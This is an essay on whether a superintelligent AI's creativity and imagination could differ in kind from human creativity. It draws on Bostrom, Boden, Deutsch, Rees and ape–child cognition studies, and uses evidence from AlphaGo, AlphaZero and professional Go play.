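# Would a superintelligent AI's creativity and imagination be beyond human ones in kind?

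## What the claim says and what it takes for granted

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many people who write about it argue or assume that it would outdo people in creativity and imagination as well as in calculation and memory. Some also claim that its ideas would be beyond human ones in kind, so that more time, more people or better schooling would not close the gap. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "in kind" means, and it can mean at least three things.

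The idea of superintelligence has included creativity from the start. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good's machine would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, until human intelligence was far behind. This argument depends on invention, because a machine that calculated superbly but never had a new idea about machine design would not start the process. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers starts from Good's reasoning and rebuilds it premise by premise.

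### Three forms of superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An early version, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, first written in 1997), describes an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in nearly every field, "including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". Bostrom leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. He rules out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, although they manage tasks that no individual could. They also do worse than one brain at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

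With that exclusion, the standard is the best individual brain, so a system could exceed it and still discover less than ten thousand physicists do together.

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, sets out his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that splits into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, and it need not be better or faster at what people can already do. Bostrom explains quality by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental capacity. The guide compares the three forms to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or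 baking better cakes.

The claim about creativity concerns the quality of creative work, not its speed or quantity. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so making a mind faster, with no other change, does not make it more intelligent. The same goes for creativity, so a machine that wrote an ordinary novel every second would be remarkable for its speed rather than its creativity.

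Quality is also the form that Bostrom defines least well. In *Quality superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Pablo and Leo condense his definition to a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". Readers of the book have complained that this is circular, because it defines higher quality as being qualitatively more intelligent. One proposed fix is to define quality as the ability to solve vastly more complex problems. This avoids the circularity but suits proofs better than poems, since a great poem need not solve a complex problem. Another fix is to distinguish quality from speed by what happens as a system improves. A steady rise in speed steadily reduces the time each task takes, while a rise in quality may make some tasks go quite suddenly from hopeless to easy.

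### Creativity and imagination

Psychologists mostly define creativity by its products. Under what they call the standard definition, a product is creative if it is new and valuable, and people or processes are creative to the extent that they produce such things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) links the value condition to Kant's remark that there can be "original nonsense": a random string of letters may be new, but nobody would be praised for producing it. Some authors add further conditions. The philosopher Margaret Boden requires that the product be surprising, and *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2019) finds the same idea in the psychologist Jerome Bruner's 1962 phrase "effective surprise". Others require that the product be made by an agent, which excludes natural objects such as snowflakes.

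Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and whoever came second was no less creative for it. Boden therefore separates what is new to its maker (psychological creativity) from what is new in all of history (historical creativity). A machine that worked out calculus with no access to either man's writings would be creative in the psychological sense, but this would be no evidence that it could go beyond people, since two people have already done the same.

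Value is the harder condition, and philosophers disagree about it over the case of an ingenious instrument of torture. Berys Gaut counts the instrument as creative because it is good of its kind, even though it is not good. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird think that even a torture device that fails at torturing can be creative, and they drop the value condition. Anyone who holds that a machine's creations would be better than people's faces the same dispute, because "better" needs a standard.

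Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at something new, which she summarises in an essay for IAI. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Niels Bohr did when he compared the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new that an accepted set of rules already allowed. Her example is Dickens, who put seven adjectives before the noun when he described Scrooge. English grammar sets no limit on the number. Transformational creativity changes a rule so that something previously impossible becomes possible. Portrait painters had long kept to a single viewpoint, which gives a face in profile one eye. The cubists dropped that convention, and Picasso's *The Weeping Woman* (1937) has two eyes on the same side of her face.

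The "kind" in "beyond human in kind" has a different meaning from Boden's kinds of creativity. Transformational creativity differs in kind from exploratory creativity, but Picasso achieved it, so a machine that changed the rules of an art or a science would be doing what some people have already done. Boden also does not think that changing rules is the hard part for a computer. She points out that some programs make random changes to their own rules, but often lack any way to tell which results are worth keeping.

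Imagination is a looser notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) defines imagining as representing "without aiming at things as they actually, presently, and subjectively are". Someone can form a mental picture of King's College on fire, treat the fire as a fiction without picturing anything (some philosophers doubt that this happens), or build up the scene piece by piece. People can also imagine how events unfold. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, children at a pretend tea party with empty cups saw one cup tip over, and then imagined that cup as empty and the others as full. The word therefore covers images, suppositions and simulated courses of events, all of which represent what is not present.

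It is doubtful that imagination is a single ability. Kendall Walton, who wrote perhaps the most influential recent book on the subject, admitted that he could not state what all imaginings share, and Bence Nanay argues that they have no single thing in common. Amy Kind treats forming mental images as a skill, something people do at will, more or less well, and better with practice. If she is right, it at least makes sense to ask how far a machine could surpass people at it. But someone can be good at it without being creative. For example, a person who daydreams about the same holiday every evening imagines a great deal without creating anything new.

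### Three readings of "beyond human in kind"

On the degree reading, a superintelligence would be far more creative than people on scales that also apply to people. *Superintelligent* (2016), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, grades performance in a domain from subhuman through "par-human", "weakly superhuman" (better than everybody most of the time) and "strongly superhuman" (better than everybody by a significant margin) to optimal, where improvement is impossible. The degree reading places a superintelligence at strongly superhuman in creative work. The evidence for it would be ordinary, such as verdicts from judges who do not know which works are the machine's, counts of important problems solved, and test scores. The machine's lead over the best people would have to be large compared with the differences among those people. The scale would also have to rate works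 rather than output per hour, so that speed is not mistaken for creativity.

Chalmers defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The wording suggests a difference of degree, but the example introduces a difference in kind, because a mouse cannot prove theorems at all.

On the reach reading, a superintelligence would produce things that no person or group of people could produce with any feasible time and tools. Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which can do tasks that people in practice cannot, is a version of this. The limit to what is feasible matters because, given unlimited paper and years, people could work through the steps of any computer program by hand, so in that thin sense nothing a digital machine produces is out of their reach. Bostrom also argues that his three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct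 reach", the tasks each is suited to, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. By the same logic, everything a superintelligence makes is within the indirect reach of the people who build it. The reading is therefore empty unless the permitted tools exclude the superintelligence itself.

Evidence for the reach reading is hard to get, because people may fail to produce something they are able to produce. If a machine solved a problem that experts had worked on for a century, that would show only that they had not solved it yet. A better test would be to withhold the machine's answer, tell several strong teams that an answer exists, and give them years and good instruments to find it. Repeated failure by such teams across many problems would make the case strong. Any answers they did find would, at least in those instances, be within human reach.

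The comprehension reading makes the strongest claim, that people could not understand some of a superintelligence's creations, or see their value, even when taught. Yudkowsky (2015) describes the closest idea in the AI literature in *Cognitive uncontainability*. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or predict sharply what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but not in the physical world, since the novice knows it will not reach out and upset the pieces. Superior intelligence is the classic cause of uncontainability, but not the only one. Surprise alone is poor evidence of superior intelligence, because a program that is less competent than people overall may still surprise them by searching where they find it hard to look.

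Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form with someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. This person might think of running river water over nearby surfaces, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a good answer without a demonstration or explanation. The companion entry *strong uncontainability*, which sets the example in the 10th century, explains that the design uses physical laws the observer has never heard of. Even a complete blueprint would look useless until somebody explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

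The example does not establish the comprehension reading, because the medieval observer and the modern engineer have the same sort of brain and differ in what they know. A few years of teaching would enable the observer to understand the sketch. The companion entry notes this difference but leaves open whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to people even after they had seen them at work, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. The comprehension reading is true only if the answer is yes. The physicist David Deutsch answers no, because he holds that people can in principle grasp any explanation that any mind can.

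The evidence would support a yes if able and willing people failed to follow a creation after long and patient teaching, and an independent check showed that the creation was good, as the cold room shows that the air conditioner works. Without the check, nobody could tell a work beyond human understanding from nonsense. Early rejection would not be enough evidence. Boden notes that transformational work often pleases only a handful of people at first because it breaks a rule they had accepted, and that many of the others later come to value it.

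One of the three readings can be true when another is false. A machine might write far better novels than any living novelist, but only novels that a more gifted human could have written. A discovery might lie outside human reach and still be easy to understand, much as the combination of a safe is hard to find but easy to try. And a quality superintelligence need not be better at what people already do, so its work could lie outside human reach without any lead in degree.

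### The premises

To get from "superintelligent" to "creative beyond people in kind", an argument needs roughly four premises:

1. Intelligence is a general ability.
2. Creativity follows from it.
3. Human ability is not near a ceiling.
4. Creative value can be ranked across makers.

Luke Muehlhauser (2012) states the generality premise plainly when he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning how well an agent brings about what it prefers, across many sorts of problem, for the resources it spends. Chalmers acknowledges that his own argument would make no sense unless intelligence were a real property by which different systems can be ranked. Critics who think that intelligence has many dimensions contest this. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds three notions of intelligence in Bostrom's book: the ability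 to do most of the mental tasks that humans do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Writing good fiction is already part of intelligence in the first sense, but in the third sense it would have to follow from skill at prediction and planning.

The claim assumes that creativity follows from intelligence. Bostrom (2009) builds this premise into his definition of intelligence in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that came before the book of the same name. He counts creativity as part of intelligence, along with social intuition and wisdom, and infers that a superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than people are. But this definition doesn't guarantee that engineers who build a superb planner will also have built a superb composer, which is what the premise means as a claim about the world.

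The ceiling premise concerns room for improvement both in the mind and in the work it does. Chalmers thinks human processing is unlikely to be anywhere close to what physics permits, and Bostrom expects that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter even more than raw speed. Some work, however, leaves no room for improvement. A person who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe already plays perfectly, so no intellect can do better. The claim about creativity therefore depends on mathematics, physics, music and fiction being unlike tic-tac-toe, with a great deal still possible beyond the best that people have made. That room need not be endless. Yudkowsky compares it to the heat of a supernova, which is finite but still extreme.

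How much the argument relies on ranking creations depends on the reading. Someone who thinks a machine's symphonies would surpass Mahler's by a wide margin needs a standard that applies to both composers. The reach reading requires only that a creation has some value and that no human could have made it. The comprehension reading requires an odder standard, one that still holds where people cannot see the value for themselves. A thermometer can show whether a cooling machine works, and a computer can check the steps of a proof, but it is much less clear what could show the value of a poem that no human reader could appreciate.

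## Chimpanzees, humans and the question of a higher level

The usual evidence that one mind can exceed another in kind comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Some humans understand quantum theory, but no chimpanzee does, and nobody expects that teaching would help. Yet the two species are closely related and have similar brains. If a fairly small biological change made that difference, another change might produce minds whose ideas are as far beyond humans as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees.

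### The argument and its premises

In his talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom compares Kanzi, an ape who learned about 200 word symbols, with Ed Witten, the physicist who set off the second revolution in string theory. He says their brains are "basically the same thing", except that Witten's is a little larger and may have a few tricks in its wiring. He argues that the differences cannot be very complicated, because only about 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. Yet these minor changes took us from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. Bostrom concludes that any further change to whatever does the thinking could have enormous consequences.

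In an essay for the New Statesman (2010), the astronomer Martin Rees uses the same comparison to suggest that some aspects of reality may elude human understanding as surely as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee. He expects science to meet such limits first in very complex systems, above all the human brain. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014), titled after the belief he wants scientists to give up, Rees adds a reason from evolution. Human brains have changed little since people lived on the African savannah, and they evolved to cope with things on a human scale. He finds it remarkable that they can make sense of atoms and galaxies at all, and sees no reason to expect them to make sense of everything.

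Hardly anyone disputes that chimpanzees cannot grasp quantum theory and that some people can. The argument also requires that a small change in individual brains made the difference and that a further change could make a comparable one, and both of these claims are more doubtful.

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) puts human brains at roughly three times the size of great apes' brains, so "small" and "a little larger" understate the change. But Bostrom's argument depends on the change being simple, and tripling the amount of tissue may well be. This would even help his case, since more of the same is the easiest thing to add to a machine. He points out that a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can be the size of a warehouse.

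It is harder to show that the change in brains explains the difference in what people understand. If Rees is right that brains have hardly changed since the savannah, then people had brains capable of learning quantum theory long before anyone developed it. A Stone Age adult knew no more quantum theory than a chimpanzee does, but a Stone Age baby brought up today could learn it. So the biological change made people able to learn such theories, but people still had to build up the knowledge.

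### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues compared two hypotheses about what the biological change did. The general intelligence hypothesis holds that a larger brain does everything better, from remembering to planning, so humans should beat apes by about the same margin on every sort of task. The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, communicating with them and working out what they intend. On this view, children use these skills to absorb what their group knows, and most other human abilities follow from that.

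A fair test needed humans who had not yet learned much, so the researchers chose 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year and were years away from reading and school. They compared them with 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. None had seen the tests before. Each child and ape did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Ten tasks concerned the physical world (space, quantities and causes) and six concerned other individuals.

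| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Tracking a reward after it changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

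The children and the chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, and the children scored twice as high on the social ones. This is not what the general intelligence hypothesis predicts. The widest gap was in learning from a demonstration, the skill that matters most for passing on knowledge. Earlier studies had found dogs worse than chimpanzees at physical tasks but better at social ones, which provides some independent support for treating social skill as separate.

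The study is limited by its comparison of toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. It measures what children start with rather than what an adult human brain can do, so a general advantage in reasoning that appears at age eight would not show up. The score for learning from a demonstration rests on only three trials per participant. Humans also designed and ran all the tests, although the researchers report that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, results did not differ significantly between human and ape partners.

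The children also did better than both ape species on three of the four tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow for another explanation, that the distinctive human ability is to understand hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Much of physics consists of finding hidden causes. If this explanation is right, the step from ape to human was a step in the ability to explain things, and Bostrom's comparison looks stronger than under the cultural hypothesis.

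If the cultural hypothesis is right, comparing Kanzi with Witten is misleading, because Witten learned mathematics that thousands of people had developed over centuries and that no individual could have reinvented in one lifetime. Michael Tomasello, one of the researchers behind the 2007 study, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich have both argued that accumulated culture explains human abilities more than individual brainpower does. The 2007 paper even predicts that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

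Bostrom's answer, in his 2014 book, is that members of isolated hunter-gatherer bands have skills no other animal has, although they do not belong to any giant collective intelligence. But a small band has a culture too, so the example separates brain from culture poorly. The apes in the 2007 study are better evidence for him, because they grew up in close contact with human carers and still did not pick up human ways of learning. Culture may explain most of the difference between humans and other apes, but taking part in it requires a certain sort of brain.

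The cultural explanation weakens the last step of the argument. If the decisive change gave our ancestors access to a growing stock of shared knowledge, people already have that access. A machine might use the stock much better, because it could hold far more of it in one mind and pass on everything it had learned by copying itself. That may be a huge advantage, but the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show that it would be a second change of the same sort.

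None of this refutes Rees. An essay on Gizmodo that uses his comparison involving Einstein and the chimpanzee describes language as a "qualitative leap" that made cumulative expertise possible, but still expects that some of reality may be beyond human brains. One such leap is poor evidence about whether there is another. Someone who had only seen ice melt would not know whether heating the water further would just make it warmer or eventually cause another change.

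### Deutsch's reply

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks no higher level exists. His argument in *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, has two parts, one about hardware and one about explanation.

Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that human brains have the hardware to think anything an artificial mind can think, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity". His reasoning is that all thinking is a form of computation, and some computers are universal, which means that their basic operations, combined in the right order, can reproduce the computations of any other computer. Brains are universal, since a person with enough paper can follow any program by hand. Technology can make up for the limits on both memory and speed. People have been extending their memories since they invented writing and tallying, and if somebody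 builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

In the interview, Deutsch considers an objection he attributes to Rees, that extraterrestrials might have hardware adapted to concepts people cannot form, in which case no amount of extra memory would help. Deutsch answers that a specialised part of a brain is still a computing device that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the other parts, so an artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job. A person born without the part for mathematical insight, if there is one, could have an artificial one fitted.

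But if people could not understand something even with added hardware, Deutsch thinks this would mean that the world is not explicable. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he compares this idea to an appeal to the supernatural, because assuming a realm that only superhuman minds could explain is as arbitrary as assuming a realm of gods. Anyone can claim such a limit about anything, so he asks for an explanation of why the limit exists. Mathematics does have limits with explanations, since mathematicians have proved that some statements are undecidable. Deutsch doubts that even these would stop physics. If a law of nature contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists would be unable to make some predictions, but they could still write the function down and study its properties.

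In Deutsch's view, chimpanzees lack the right program. He thinks somebody could in principle transfer a human mind into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to the neurons, without adding any hardware (he also thinks this would be highly immoral, because it would create a person with a deficient brain). A mind either can create explanations or cannot, and one that can is a universal explainer, able in principle to create any explanation that any mind can. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers. A superintelligence would be one too, perhaps far faster and more knowledgeable than humans, but there would be no higher level for it to reach.

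Deutsch's account of how people crossed the line resembles the cultural one. He argues that the benefits of innovation cannot have driven the evolution of the human brain, because for hundreds of thousands of years there was almost no innovation. In his view, the brain evolved because it helped people preserve what their group already knew. A learner who imitates somebody cutting a groove in wood and gathering dry kindling has to guess what the person is trying to do, and that guess is a small explanation. People used this ability to copy their elders for most of its history, and only much later to develop quantum theory.

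### Running a program and having an idea

Universality of explanation is a conjecture, and it does not follow from universality of computation, which is a well-understood mathematical property. Deep Dish's *Book Review* of *The Beginning of Infinity* illustrates this with a Game Boy, which a hobbyist can modify to run any program but which does not write poetry or explore the cosmos. Being able to run any program it is given does not by itself enable a computer to come up with explanations.

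If an ape's brain could run a human mind, as Deutsch suggests, then it is roughly as universal as a human brain. Yet no chimpanzee understands quantum theory. Universal hardware is therefore not enough for understanding quantum theory, and it cannot guarantee that humans can understand everything else. Deutsch would agree, since he attributes the difference between apes and humans to the program. But then a superintelligence might have a program that humans lack, much as chimpanzees lack ours.

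He can answer that people could install it. But an ape given a human mind would be a person in an ape's body, and nobody would conclude that chimpanzees could understand physics all along. Similarly, if engineers had to rebuild someone's mind before that person could follow a superintelligence's ideas, that would hardly show that the ideas were within human understanding. Deutsch is probably right that no barrier separates humans from whatever they could become, but the comprehension reading is about people with roughly the minds they have now.

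So Deutsch's case depends on the claim that the ability to explain is all or nothing. Patel questions this. Between 21 and 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level on a national literacy survey, where people cannot do things like totalling a bank deposit slip, so Patel asks whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replies that, brain damage aside, their difficulty comes from culture and interest, like that of a man who says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel also describes a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, which looks like a little creativity. Deutsch attributes this to an inherited program sophisticated enough to work in surroundings no cat has met.

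Both replies are possible, but a critic who thinks that explaining comes in degrees can account for the same facts more simply. Deutsch accepts that no experiment could refute his view that every interesting problem can be solved, and defends it by arguing that each alleged exception is a bad explanation. Deep Dish finds his ideas exciting but complains that he says little about what creativity is, so the concept can be stretched to fit any awkward case.

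The comparison with the supernatural also depends on the claim that the ability to explain is all-or-nothing. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees, but it is not supernatural. Rees only has to suppose that one kind of mind can explain some things that another cannot. Deutsch can reply that chimpanzees do not explain anything, so they do not show what an explainer might miss. But if a mind can be capable of explaining some things and not others, human minds might be limited in this way.

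Another objection, raised by Rees, is that "being computable isn't the same as being conceptually graspable". Anyone who has learned some geometry can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody could picture the intricate shape of the Mandelbrot set from the short procedure that generates it, although a computer draws it easily. In a related thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, somebody who followed a conversation program by hand could produce fluent Chinese answers without knowing a word of the language. If there is any understanding in the room, it belongs to the whole arrangement of person, rules and paper. By the same reasoning, a person who worked through a superintelligence's program with a pencil would not necessarily understand what it was thinking.

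Deutsch doesn't need to claim otherwise, because he thinks people understand by creating explanations and not merely by executing steps. One of Rees's other examples supports this view. Mathematicians study breaking waves using concepts such as viscosity and turbulence, instead of following the water atom by atom. These concepts leave out nearly all the detail but keep what matters, so a brain that can attend to only a few things at once can still understand the waves. People might grasp a superintelligence's ideas in the same way, if somebody found the right concepts.

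That is a large "if", because some creations might have no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. Neither Deutsch nor Rees proves the point either way. Evidence from actual cases is probably more useful here than further argument, and two kinds already exist: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with AI in November 2026, and attempts to teach a chess program's concepts to grandmasters.

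### What people could do, and at what cost

Deutsch's exception for speed and memory is a large one. If a machine carries out 10^15 steps in one second, a person doing one step a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to repeat the work, more than five times as long as humans and chimpanzees have been separate. In eighty years, the person would repeat about 2.5 millionths of a second of the machine's work.

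In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why gaps like this matter to philosophy as well as to engineering. He argues that we should usually ask how quickly the computing resources needed grow with the size of a problem, rather than whether the problem is computable at all, since almost every problem people want to solve is computable. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, which stays manageable as n grows. Trying every possible proof of n binary digits takes 2^n steps. For n = 1,000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before any computer finished. Aaronson holds that quantitative gaps this vast count as qualitative ones, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

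Tools can close the gap of 32 million years, because anyone with the same machine gets the result in a second, even though no human works through the steps. Deutsch is right that a gap of this sort does not create a permanent hierarchy of minds. His argument does not extend to a gap that grows exponentially, because tools do not close it.

A text of 300 characters is about two or three sentences long. With 30 symbols (the letters, a space and some punctuation), there are 30^300 such texts, or about 10^443. They include every poem and every law of nature that can be written in that space with those symbols. A beginner could write a program to list them all, but a machine that produced 10^15 texts a second would need about 10^428 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even if the program finished, somebody would still have to pick out the good texts. So although the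 beginner can "produce" all of these works in principle, that ability means little here.

By the same arithmetic, a searcher 10^15 times faster than a person can exhaust texts only about ten characters longer, since 30^10 is a little under 10^15. Speed alone would therefore not take a superintelligence far into the space of possible ideas. It would need a way to reach good ideas without trying the rest. Deutsch agrees that this space is much too large for exhaustive search, and adds that thinkers have no fixed target in it, because they revise their aims as they go.

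Such ways exist, and some are enormously better than others. Aaronson's example is the old complaint that evolution is like a tornado assembling a jumbo jet in a junkyard. The tornado could succeed, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of parts. Simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows far more slowly, as a fixed power of the number of variables. If a machine's way of finding ideas were better than people's by a similar margin, it would produce things that no human team could in any feasible time. This is the reach reading, and Deutsch's argument does not rule it out, because he claims only that the limits of speed and memory are removable in principle. Whether a machine would have such an advantage in physics or in fiction is an empirical question that complexity theory does not answer. Deutsch's argument is even less of an objection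 to the degree reading, since he never denies that one mind can be faster and know more than another.

Complexity theory gives a reason to distinguish what a mind can find from what it can understand. For many problems, an answer seems much easier to check than to find. Nearly all specialists believe this difference is real, although they have not proved it (this is the P versus NP problem). Aaronson writes that if it were not real, it would be as if anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. A superintelligence might therefore find things that people could never have found but could quickly recognise as good.

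### Cognitive closure

The idea that some truths are permanently closed to human minds is older than the debate about superintelligence. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce an understanding of it. Monkeys may be able to understand things that rats cannot, and people may be able to understand things that monkeys cannot. McGinn argued that the link between brain and consciousness is closed to people, though he thought it was neither supernatural nor inexplicable in itself. He thought the obstacle lay in human concepts, a possibility that Deutsch rejects.

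Thomas Nagel had already suggested that there may be facts people could never represent, because the human mind is not built to use the right concepts. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he imagines people whose mental age never rises above nine. They can talk and reason about many things, but they cannot understand general relativity. If one of them argued that nothing exists beyond what they could come to conceive, that person would be wrong, and Nagel sees no guarantee that ordinary adults are better placed. Unlike chimpanzees, nine-year-olds can explain things, so Deutsch would have to say that such people could get to relativity with enough time, memory and interest, or that something is wrong with their hardware. But Nagel assumes that they could not get there, so his example shows that a limited explainer is conceivable without showing that one is possible.

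David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, asks whether something might be as far outside human thought as the idea of a question is outside the life of a paramecium, a single-celled organism. He calls language perhaps the most important "cognitive prosthesis" humanity has developed, but stresses how limited it is. Human mathematics and science consist of finite strings of symbols, so they may share its limits. Wolpert suspects that writing, which Deutsch treats as removing the limits of the brain, may bring limits of its own.

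The point about finite strings is weaker than it seems if the superior mind is a digital computer, because everything such a machine stores or sends is also a finite string. The machine could still have concepts that give some of those strings a meaning people cannot find in them, which is the comprehension reading again. The gap between apes and humans does not establish that reading, since the gap may be that humans have culture and explanation and apes do not. Deutsch has no proof that anything able to explain can explain everything, so he has not refuted the reading either.

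One of Wolpert's suggestions for finding out is to ask our successors. If they said they had ideas of this kind, people who had found them reliable on other matters would have a reason to believe them, even without understanding a single example.

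## Go and chess programs that found new ideas

Board games are the clearest case where machines already outperform every human. They also have an undisputed standard of value, since a good move is one that helps to win, whether or not anyone understands why. So in Go and chess, at least, researchers can study what people can do with superhuman ideas that already exist.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Players have about 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*.

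### How the programs choose a move

Go has too many possible continuations for any computer to try them all. Judging a position is also difficult, because all stones are worth the same and counting them is little help in telling who is ahead. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick random games from a position and favours the moves that win most often. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective, says this brought programs to the level of experienced amateurs, though they beat top professionals only with a four-stone head start.

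DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks. The policy network learned from 30 million positions in strong players' games to estimate where an expert would move. The program then played millions of games against itself, and the value network learned from those games to predict the winner. During a game, the policy network proposes moves, the search looks ahead, and the value network helps judge the positions the search reaches.

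The search gives each candidate move a score with two parts. One is the average result of the lines it has examined through that move. The other is a bonus proportional to P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all moves in that position. The bonus steers the search towards moves an expert would play, but it shrinks as n grows. Suppose the favourite has a probability of 0.3 and another move has 0.0001. If the search has tried only the favourite, the two bonuses become equal after about 3,000 tries. If the unlikely move then turns out well, its average result leads the search to keep trying it.

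Later programs learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero began with random play, and its search usually chose better moves than its network proposed. Training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, which improved the next round of searches. SMARTmania reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat an older version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. AlphaZero used the same method for chess.

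### Moves 37 and 78

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's on the fourth. Players learn to avoid this because it usually gives the opponent too much territory along the side. The computer scientist Sarah Dean recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it. DeepMind's engineers found that the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, and lost both the game and the match, 4–1. He said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

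The estimate measures how unusual the move was for people, not how good it was. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's value in the search must have been very high to outweigh such a low probability. AlphaGo's model of human experts gave the move almost no chance, but AlphaGo chose it after looking ahead.

Lee's only win, in the fourth game, depended on a surprising move of his own. Many professionals called his 78th move divine, and AlphaGo had also given a person a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it, according to Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning*. AlphaGo had been ahead, but it replied badly. A strong move that surprises a model of human experts is therefore not by itself a sign of a superhuman mind, since Lee found one too, in limited time. But he could not play at AlphaGo's level for the whole match.

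On a Google Arts & Culture page, Fan Hui, a professional who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, attributed move 37 to the program's freedom from human tradition. That description better suits AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, than the version that played Lee, which started with them. But learning without human games does not produce a completely alien way of playing. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game.

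### What professionals learned

The best evidence on how people responded comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and scored each one with KataGo, a superhuman program. If KataGo's choice would win 55 percent of the time and the player's choice 52 percent, the move scores 97 out of 100. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game in the data, and called that move novel.

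Move quality improved comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from precedent earlier in the game. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel ones by about 1.1. Novel moves had been 0.6 points worse than familiar ones on average before the superhuman programs arrived, but were only about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

The timing of the improvement and two tests against memorisation make it likely that professionals learned something general, rather than only memorising the programs' moves. Quality rose even among the 60 percent or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time nearly every game had reached a position not found in the records. However, the study has no comparison group of professionals who avoided AI, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused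 the improvement.

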